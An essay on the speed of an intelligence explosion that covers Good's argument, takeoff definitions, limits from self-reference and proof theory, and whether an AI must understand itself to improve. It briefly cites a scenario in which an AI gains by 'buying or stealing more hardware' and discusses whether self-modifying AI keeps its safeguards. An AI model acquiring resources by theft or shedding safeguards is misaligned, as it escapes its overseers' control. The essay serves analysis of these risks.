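# Software Complexity, Self-Understanding and the Speed of an Intelligence Explosion

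## The claim of a rapid intelligence explosion and the software it concerns

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which speeds up further improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, and for decades afterwards people discussed it mostly outside universities, in internet forums and popular books. It has since become a practical matter, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, conclude from preliminary evidence that software advances alone could set off an explosion.

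Much of the disagreement is about speed. Even an AI much cleverer than its designers may advance slowly enough for people to follow if each improvement to its software takes years of work, but it may advance too fast for them if improvements are easy to find and quick to install. The speed therefore depends partly on what an AI's software is and whether the AI has to understand that software to improve it.

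### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

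The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, and so on.

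Good's argument has a small gap because he compared the machine with any one human, while thousands of people work together to design today's AI systems. A machine that outperforms each of them individually might not outperform the whole group. The usual solution is to run many copies of the machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems do AI research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

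Good (1962) had already described the process more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a little more on one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever advanced. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. In a 1959 report, later examined by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), he had estimated that a useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. Both dates were wrong, but his argument is conditional and does not depend on them.

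It does depend on four claims, and later critics have gone for different ones:

1. The machine can work on its own design. Good assumed that people could teach it how it was built. Anyone who holds that no system can understand itself rejects the argument here.
2. It can improve that design. Critics who think intelligent software is too complex to improve at will deny this, or allow it only for small changes. Good himself admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.
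3. The gains continue. One better machine is no explosion if its successor is barely better again. Critics reply that research yields diminishing returns as people use up the easy discoveries.
4. The gains come quickly. Even a brilliant designer may have to wait for experiments, for computing power or for a long training run.

Good's definition supports the second claim fairly well, at least for the first round, since the machine surpasses human designers by definition. It supports the last two much less. Getting from one better machine to an unbroken series requires an assumption like the one Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether that is true depends on how hard design problems become, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

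### Whether, how fast and how smoothly

Whether an intelligence explosion happens, how fast it goes and whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A person can answer each without committing to an answer on the others.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on whether gains in intelligence sustain themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of a rapid explosion, illustrated this with a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used k as a metaphor for the return on intelligence that a system invests in improving itself. If k is below one, self-improvement fizzles out, perhaps because each further gain in performance requires exponentially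 more computing. If k is slightly above one, it continues steadily, as growth in the world economy has for decades. If k is well above one, intelligence explodes. Yudkowsky took the explosive case seriously because an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a bigger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do.

The same example shows that speed also depends on how long each round takes. The first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. At the same k on prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration and disclaimed any argument by analogy, but the distinction between return per round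 and speed also applies to AI. The length of a round in AI development is the generation time, the time from using a system to having its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected generation time, and that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless generation time shrinks towards zero.

Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Speed would grow without limit within four years if physics allowed it. This process makes the machines faster but not more intelligent. Chalmers treated the two explosions as logically independent, though he thought they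 would work well together.

Some definitions of an intelligence explosion specify its speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) required human-level AI to lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity, and Chan and colleagues mean that years of advances are compressed into months or less. Chalmers required only that each stage follow the last within decades, so someone could accept his conclusion and still reject the faster explosion the others describe.

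Takeoff is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. In one usage, a takeoff is fast if it lasts weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses different ranges in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast in the first usage and moderate in Bostrom's. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but *Superintelligence 6* finds his case for this unconvincing.

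Other writers use "slow" in senses that have little to do with calendar time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the vocabulary, gives the AI researcher Paul Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This tests whether the change gives economic warning. The economist Robin Hanson was also labelled "slow" because he did not expect one project to outstrip the rest of the world, yet he argued that AI could double the world economy in months.

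Smoothness needs a separate measure from speed. Katja Grace, who studies technological forecasting, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. Smooth progress can still be very fast. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would also arrive at an earlier date, which makes sense if weaker systems speed up the research that produces stronger ones. A jump can also happen without an explosion. For example, a single new algorithm might sharply improve every system but lead to no further advances.

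### What an AI's own software consists of

Good's argument concerns a machine's design, while later writers describe an AI improving its own software. In a present-day system, "software" covers several quite different things. Frontier companies publish few figures about them, so the sizes below are order-of-magnitude estimates based largely on open systems.

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from | Rough size |
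|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Prepares the data and sets the weights | People and AI systems write it | About 600 lines for a bare teaching version; millions with the general libraries beneath it |
| Training data | Supplies the examples and practice tasks that the network learns from | People wrote most of the original text; companies filter it and AI systems generate more | Trillions of word fragments |
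| Weights | Turn an input into an output | Training produces them | Hundreds of billions of numbers or more |
| Scaffold | Gives the trained model tools, memory and instructions | People and AI systems write it | From about a hundred lines to hundreds of thousands |
| Serving system | Runs the weights on many chips at once and returns the answers | People and AI systems write it | Tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, plus libraries |

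The teaching version is nanoGPT, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which defines a small language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. Among large systems, the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion word fragments.

Almost all of such a system's capability comes from its weights, which no one wrote by hand. The training code specifies the network's structure and a procedure for adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. A programmer could read all of that code and learn almost nothing about how the trained model answers a question on contract law. AI also now writes some of the code that people can read. Anthropic reports, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from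 low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The early debate mostly pictured a different kind of program, one that people write by hand and that then reads its own source code and edits it to become better at editing. Yudkowsky called this a seed AI from around 2000. The online magazine Foom traces the idea's appeal to one of the oldest speculations about machine intelligence, that a machine would modify itself more easily than an animal could because source code is much simpler than living tissue. A seed AI's whole design is in its readable source code, so a good programmer could hope to trace what a changed line would do. The improved version would be ready as soon as the program restarted. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky described an intelligence explosion in which an AI made its first large gains by "rewriting its own software", or by buying or stealing more hardware.

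Good's picture was closer to present practice. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in 1962 he compared training a brain-like machine to training a baby, first through demonstration with positive and negative reinforcement, then through talking, again with reinforcement. He had also remarked that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decisions. His argument required a machine to design a better machine, not to edit itself. The move from hand-written to trained systems therefore weakens the argument for seed AI more than it weakens Good's.

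For this reason the broad sense of recursive self-improvement is the useful one: improvement of a system by that system or its successors, where each gain helps produce the next. Ord includes both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, even when humans still do nearly all the work. This definition also covers very weak feedback. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time for the next improvement. Feedback this weak would take a very long time to have much effect.

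The length of one improvement cycle depends on which part of the system changes. An AI that rewrites its scaffold can try the result within minutes. A better serving system makes the same model faster or cheaper to run, so more copies can work at once, but it doesn't make any copy more intelligent. New training code or data has its full effect only after another training run. The largest runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model with shorter rounds of further training. Even so, software can be improved much faster than hardware, where improvements typically have to wait years for factories and data centres. At present, an AI cannot find what needs changing by reading its weights, the way a seed AI would find the line to change in its source code.

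### Two objections

One objection to a rapid intelligence explosion is that an intelligent system's software is too complex for any human or machine to improve quickly. Another is that no system can understand itself, or at least not well enough to redesign itself. If correct, this second objection would be a serious problem for defenders of the explosion who, like Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, made an AI's understanding of its own design a precondition for it. To support their case, critics argue that science advances by many small steps and cite historical examples such as the invention of calculus.

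## What a program can and cannot work out about itself

People who claim that no system can understand itself often cite mathematical results about self-reference, especially those of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Most of these results concern something narrower than understanding. A program that redesigns itself might need to do four things: get a complete description of itself, store that description, predict its own behavior, and prove that a changed version would be better. Getting and storing the description are easy. There are limits on prediction and proof, but they are too narrow to show that no system can understand itself.

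### Getting a complete description

A complete self-description can seem impossible, because it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. The recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, removes this worry. The easiest way to see how is through a program that prints its own source code. University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives one in the programming language Python:

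```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The trick also works in English, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* shows with a sentence much like this one:

> Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

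Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. There is no regress because the same text is used both as an instruction to follow and as words to copy.

Kleene's theorem generalises this. For any program M that takes two inputs, a program's source code and some ordinary data, the theorem guarantees that another program exists which takes only the data and does what M would do if given both that data and the new program's own source code. To build the new program, a programmer adds a short routine to M that reconstructs the full source from a stored template and gives it to M as input. Any program can therefore have a version that measures, searches or edits a copy of its own code.

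Ordinary software doesn't need the trick, since a program can usually open the file that contains its code. The theorem matters because it shows that logic doesn't prevent a program from obtaining its own code. An AI system may still be unable to read its own weights, but only because its developer's security restrictions block access.

### Storing the description

The system also needs space to store its own description. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An ordinary external hard drive can hold that, and a fast drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second can read it all in under seven minutes. If the code around the model is 100,000 lines long, at about ten tokens a line (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), it comes to a million tokens, which some current models can take in at once. The weights are far too numerous for that, but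 the system can read them in parts or write a program that computes statistics over the whole file. Human programmers work on large programs in much the same way, without seeing all the code at once.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected arguments against open-ended self-improvement in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In one, he argued that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the result. If the system writes the result to extra memory, that memory becomes part of the system and needs modelling too, so the same problem recurs.

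This is a good argument against a program that simulates its own complete state inside the memory it is simulating, but redesign rarely requires that. To change a program, a designer needs its source code and perhaps a record of how it did on some test cases, but not the current contents of every memory cell. The source code doesn't get longer when someone saves a second copy of it. A system can also run a copy of itself on another computer and observe it. One part of the argument still holds. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its models have to fit inside that world. Such models must leave things out, as an engineer's model of a bridge does.

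Self-observation is also complicated by the fact that memory can change while a program reads it. For example, a processor keeps a counter that marks which instruction it is running, and running the instructions that read the counter changes it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed that the hardware save such values at regular intervals so that the program can read a recent snapshot. Sometimes the program can also deduce a value by analysing the code. The problem hardly arises for a present-day model's weights, which normally stay fixed while the model answers questions.

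### Predicting its own behaviour

A program that has its own source code may still be unable to work out what that code will do. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The recursion theorem allows a short proof. Suppose a tester always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that gets its own source code, runs the tester on it, and runs for ever if the tester's answer is that it will stop, but stops if the answer is that it will run for ever. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no such tester can exist.

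In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it squares its input, but not properties of its code, such as whether it contains a loop. If some programs have such a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof shows that a program that could do this would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a tester could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether program A stops, one could write a new program that first runs A and then squares its input. The new program squares its input only if A stops, so the tester's answer would show whether A stops.

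Yampolskiy applied Rice's theorem to self-improvement. Being very intelligent is a property of a program's behaviour, so a system that searches through arbitrary programs has no sure way to test which of them are very intelligent, and it needs such a test to evaluate its redesigns. The argument's weakness is that the theorem rules out only a single test that works on every possible program, and still allows a complete analysis of any particular one. Anyone can work out, for example, that the two-line Python program above stops. Programmers can also write in restricted languages that make certain errors impossible, or use cautious checkers that reject every faulty program but also some sound ones. Yampolskiy granted that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

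No general method can tell whether a program will ever solve a given problem, but anyone can find out whether it solves the problem within an hour by running it for an hour. The tests that developers use to compare AI models all have a time limit like this. Schmidhuber made a related point about his own design, that Rice's theorem concerns functions over infinitely many cases, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. However, a test with a time limit gives no guarantee about cases that nobody tried.

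Prediction can still be slow when there is a time limit. Suppose that a tester could always tell, within half an hour, whether a program would stop within an hour. A program could run the tester on itself and still have nearly half an hour to do the opposite of what the tester predicted, by stopping if the prediction was that it would keep running, and running past the hour if the prediction was that it would stop. So for some programs, no general method of prediction is much faster than running them. Many programs do have shortcuts. For example, a simple formula gives the same answer as a loop that adds up the numbers from one to a million. But a developer can't count on finding a shortcut for a large AI system. Yampolskiy described a similar difficulty when he wrote that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first.

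Predicting a successor that is more intelligent than its designer is harder still. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on what they call the Vingean principle. If a system could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. A designer can still build such a successor. Programmers who lose at chess to their own programs can't foresee the programs' moves, but they can predict with some confidence that they will lose.

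Yampolskiy also attempted a formal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program R cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites its code and solves the problem. The rewriting was part of the solution, so R could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The flaw is in the meaning of "can solve". If it covers everything R might do after any amount of rewriting, the conclusion is true but doesn't rule out large improvements in speed. A program that needs a century to solve a problem today, and an hour after rewriting itself, has improved enormously, even though in this broad sense it could always solve the problem.

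### Proving that a change is an improvement

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. A further axiom defines its utility, a score for expected future success that takes computing time into account.

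The proof searcher tries out candidate rewrites along with candidate proofs, looking for a theorem that switching to a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch, and the new code may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher. Carrying on unchanged would include the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent, meaning that the machine can't get stuck with a small gain when waiting for a larger one would have been worth more.

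Some of these proofs might be easy, because the machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, without calculating the utility of either. In Schmidhuber's example, a change doubles the speed of one routine in the proof searcher, and it may be simple to prove that the gain outweighs the time needed to install it.

The machine cannot adopt many other improvements. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be real improvements that the machine can never adopt. With limited time and memory, it also misses any improvement whose proof is too long to find. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, reasoning that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely adopt changes because they worked in trials, without any proof.

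The search for proofs may also take impossibly long. In Schmidhuber's initial version, the machine tries out short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with every added instruction. If there are ten possible instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 3,000 years to run each step of that program. Schmidhuber's proof that the search is optimal ignores constant factors like this one, although the machine might shrink them if it found a useful rewrite early. Yampolskiy's longer survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), describes this general approach as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

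A separate difficulty arises when a program builds a successor that also relies on proofs. Suppose a parent program takes an action only after proving it safe, and must decide whether to build a child that follows the same rule. The parent can't predict what the child will do, but it can prove that the child will take only actions that the child has proved safe. To approve the child, the parent must infer "this action is safe" from "the child has proved this action safe". If both use the same axioms and rules, the parent has to accept that anything proved from them is true, without seeing the proofs.

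Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If a formal system strong enough for arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. A system that proved this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The parent could avoid this problem by giving the child a weaker system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation reasons with less powerful mathematics than the one before, and this can continue for only finitely many generations.

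This problem is nicknamed the Loebstacle. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, the strongest attempts to repair it lead to inconsistency. Weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination, because a system that always trusts its successors to do a task can keep putting it off.

This would be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion if AI systems could change themselves only on the basis of a proof. According to MIRI's summary, Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and studied such agents because they were the best formal model available. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch theorems under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so its safeguards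 would persist. One theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent already judges its own future choices to be good, and they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their subject is whether an AI would keep its safeguards over time, and an AI could easily become more capable without any guarantee of that.

Engineers mostly do without proof. They run the old and new versions of a program on the same tasks, compare the results, and keep the old version in case something breaks. Yampolskiy also describes this route in his longer survey, where a system with some scientific competence builds and tests its own replacement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system named after Schmidhuber's design, uses tests where that design required a proof.

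Yampolskiy described several problems with testing. A change may make a system better at chess but worse at poker, so someone has to decide whether it counts as an improvement. Nobody has a reliable way to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Small errors that do no harm at first may also build up over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.

Testing a superior intelligence is not always difficult, because many results are easier to check than to produce. A tester can time a faster program, run a simple checker over a long mathematical proof, or have two versions play each other at a game. The build-up of errors seems a more serious problem. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a grave fault that the tests miss, a thousand independent changes have about a 63% chance of introducing at least one. A careful developer would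 test each change for longer, so a careless one could improve its program faster by accepting the risk.

Proofs can also help check changes to a program. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes systems in which a person or a language model proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof holds. Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24, while adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. The checker accepts this change because the proof shows that it extends what the interpreter can do without altering its existing behavior. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Such proofs can show that a change preserves something important, but it is much harder to state "this version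 is more intelligent" as a theorem, let alone prove it.

### Building something more complex than oneself

Living things reproduce and programs can print themselves, so a thing can make a copy as complex as itself. Some critics still argue that nothing can build something more complex than itself, however well it knows its own design. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture illustrates the intuition behind this with a car factory, which seems bound to be more complex than a car because it needs robots and tools as well as the instructions for the car. The same reasoning would wrongly rule out copies of equal complexity, because a factory that makes factories would have to be more complex than itself.

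A more careful version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a million random digits almost certainly can't be printed by any program much shorter than the digits themselves. If a program takes no input, its output's complexity can't exceed the program's length by more than a small constant, because the program itself produces that output. Yampolskiy cited the argument that a machine therefore cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

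He also reported a result by Matt Mahoney about a series of programs in which each one writes the next. The first program and the number of generations, n, are enough to specify any later program. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits of complexity and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy took this to mean that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

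The mathematics is sound, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. Adding random digits to a program raises its complexity without making it better. The measure also ignores computing time. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would take impractically long to choose its first move. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Its weights look complicated, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because the training code and a record of the random choices would in principle be enough to reproduce them. The complexity bound allows computation to turn a modest amount of code into a very strong player, as it did here.

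The bound also assumes that the program takes no input, while AI systems take in a great deal. The training code for Llama 3.1 is far smaller than the weights it produced, but it also processed tens of terabytes of text, all of which can contribute to the complexity of the weights. Even the Gödel machine receives inputs from its environment and can add what it observes to its theorems. A system that reads new papers or runs experiments can therefore acquire information that its original source code lacked, and its progress may depend on how quickly new information arrives.

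Yampolskiy also mentioned a physical version of the argument, which treats intelligence as a resource and compares a machine that makes more of it to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because a computer draws power while it improves its software, and no known law of physics conserves intelligence.

The mathematician John von Neumann had reached almost the opposite conclusion about machines that build machines. In a passage published in 1966, after his death, and quoted in Yampolskiy's longer survey, he proposed a "critical size" of complexity. The process of building degenerates below this size but "can become explosive" above it, with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself.

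Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine helps explain this. It included a general constructor, which builds whatever a stored description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description for the offspring. The machine therefore uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, just as a self-printing program uses its template. A machine with such a general constructor can build something more elaborate from a longer description. Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean something closer to what a machine can do than to the length of its shortest description, so his claim doesn't conflict with the Kolmogorov bound. But he gave no threshold for intelligence and no rate of growth beyond it. Something also has to supply the better description, which is the hard part for AI.

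### Possibility and speed

Most of the limits that are certain to apply are ceilings on how well any system can do. As Yampolskiy pointed out, physics restricts how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Checkers has a complete solution, so no amount of intelligence could improve on perfect play. Other problems, such as the general halting problem, have no solution. Many more probably require so much computing that even a superintelligent system could solve them only approximately. A cleverer method can sometimes find a better approximation on the same hardware, although Yampolskiy thought that better solutions to these problems would have to come from more hardware. These ceilings mean that some kinds of improvement must eventually stop, but they give no reason to think that improvement would stop near the human level.

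Yampolskiy also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A blind search through every possible mind would be hopeless, but AI researchers start from designs that already work and care about a small, highly structured set of problems.

The results on prediction and proof matter mainly for the speed of an intelligence explosion. Without a general shortcut for predicting what a program will do, a developer has to run each promising candidate, and a new model may need weeks of training before anyone can test it properly. Without proofs, the developer has to run further tests to be confident in a change. The Kolmogorov argument is also about speed once it allows for data and computing time, because both take time to obtain.

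Improvements may also shrink from one round to the next. Yampolskiy's longer survey gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own source code. It might speed itself up by 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes find nothing left to improve. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible for a program that applies the same techniques every time. A system that could invent new techniques would not have to stop there, though each new one might be harder to find than the last.

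Yampolskiy suggested that the minimum complexity a system needs to improve itself may be more than the system can understand, which would threaten the possibility of self-improvement. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and people have not worked out how their own DNA gives rise to their intelligence. Understanding might even become exponentially harder as a system grows, in which case a system that began with full knowledge of itself would lose it by improving. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It is an unproven conjecture, and it assumes that improvement requires understanding, though evolution produced the brains of squirrels and people without any understanding of how they work.

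## Whether improving an AI requires understanding it

Some defenders of an intelligence explosion think an AI has to understand itself before it can improve itself. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel named one absolute prerequisite for an explosion, that the AI be "smart enough to understand its own design". They expected any AI with human-level general intelligence to meet it. Such an AI would by definition have the full range of human intellectual abilities, and at least some humans would understand its design by the time anyone had built it, so the AI could understand its design too.

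For Loosemore and Goertzel, the explosion starts when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. Before then, research can go no faster than humans can think. They have in mind an AI with more than average human ability, because one that could run a household might count as generally intelligent and still be useless in a laboratory, as many people would be.

This argument depends on humans understanding the AI's design. With neural networks, they understand the training code but can't fully explain the weights. No one could say, for example, which of Llama 3.1's weights to change to make it better at chemistry, or what else the change would affect. An AI as good as the best human researchers would be in the same position. The argument therefore works only if an AI's "design" means its training code and doesn't include its weights.

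Loosemore and Goertzel suggested a fallback: if the software proved too hard to improve, the AI could leave it unchanged and move to hardware that ran a thousand times faster. But this undercuts their own prerequisite that the AI understand its own mind, because it would need to understand only chips.

### Chiang's case

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the *New Yorker* in 2021, that an intelligence explosion will probably never happen. He cited a remark, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. His evidence was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections between them but still can't fully explain how the worm behaves, even though a human brain has about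 86 billion neurons.

Chiang also pointed out that plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have IQs of 160, yet none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a genius.

Some proponents of an intelligence explosion reply that a designer can make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. Chiang thought this assumed that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs", and he knew of few good candidates. The most common suggestion is faster hardware. He imagined an AI as able as an average programmer, running at a hundred times human speed for a year. It would do a century of human work, which at a thousand lines of code a day is almost enough to write Windows XP. But creating a smarter AI would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might not make in a century.

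The IQ comparison probably reflects the limits of working with brains more than the nature of intelligence. AI developers routinely copy a model, alter the copy and give it the same test the same day, which nobody can do with a brain. They have made their models much more capable without becoming more intelligent themselves.

Developers can also improve neural networks without knowing what any particular weight does. They can make a network larger. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, and the larger versions do better on most tests. They can also add training data, train for longer, or let a finished model write out more of its reasoning before it answers, although each further gain tends to require more resources than the last. The worm is a better argument, because a complete list of a network's weights doesn't explain the network any more than a complete map of a worm's neurons explains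 the worm.

### Improvement by search

Evolution needed no understanding of brains to improve them, only random genetic changes and the spread of those that helped animals reproduce.

Gradient descent, the method that sets a network's weights, doesn't need understanding either. The training code first measures the network's error, such as how badly it predicted the next word in a text. It then calculates a slope for every weight, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

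new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The code repeats this with fresh text, hundreds of thousands of times or more in a large training run. Gradient descent is far more efficient than evolution, which has to try a change to find out whether it helps. Testing Llama 3.1's weights one at a time would take 405 billion runs of the network for a single step. Gradient descent calculates all the slopes together, using roughly as much computation as three runs.

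Training can also build structures that nobody planned. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that emerged in training and that the company's Claude models use for reasoning. The company announced the finding in July 2026, about nine months after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the research. People had improved the model before they understood an important part of how it worked, and there is no obvious reason an AI could not do the same. Loosemore and Goertzel were therefore wrong to call self-understanding an absolute prerequisite, unless they meant only an understanding of the training code.

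Developers can't make every decision by gradient descent, though. When they want to know whether to filter the data differently, they usually can't calculate a slope for that choice, so they have to train models both ways and compare them. Robin Hanson doubted that anyone could make large changes of this sort well. In a passage that *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes, he compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". He thought both improve best gradually.

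The reply on the same page is that an AI could improve itself in dozens or thousands of separate ways, so it doesn't need a single grand redesign. This is a good answer if the improvements are separate. Ten yes-or-no choices take about ten comparisons if they don't affect each other, but there are 1,024 combinations to consider if every choice might depend on all the others.

### Communities and copies

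Pugh's remark is about a single brain trying to understand itself, but a community can understand things that no member understands alone. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, for example, but the manufacturer's staff together do. Chiang accepted something similar, since he held that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole. *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post that disputes his conclusion, agrees with him on this.

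AI systems could form such a community quickly. Loosemore and Goertzel pointed out that once one AI had become a world expert in some field, its owners could copy it to get "an instant community of collaborating experts". The number of copies would depend on the available hardware, and identical copies might share blind spots. The work may also be harder to divide than the design of an airliner, because nobody designed a network's weights as parts with clear boundaries.

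An AI that studies a copy of itself can measure every number inside it exactly, then run the same input again with one number changed. Biologists can't do this with the worm. Their map shows which neurons connect, but only partly shows how strongly each connection acts and what signals it carries. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced one concept inside a model with another and watched its reasoning change. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote that this "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

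### What models can explain about themselves

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work inside. A large network has far too many parts for people to examine one by one, so researchers increasingly use language models to explain them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe their internal features, patterns of activity that stand for something. A small amount of training made the descriptions much more accurate. Models also explained their own computations better than other models did, and explainers generally did better the more similar they were to the model they were explaining.

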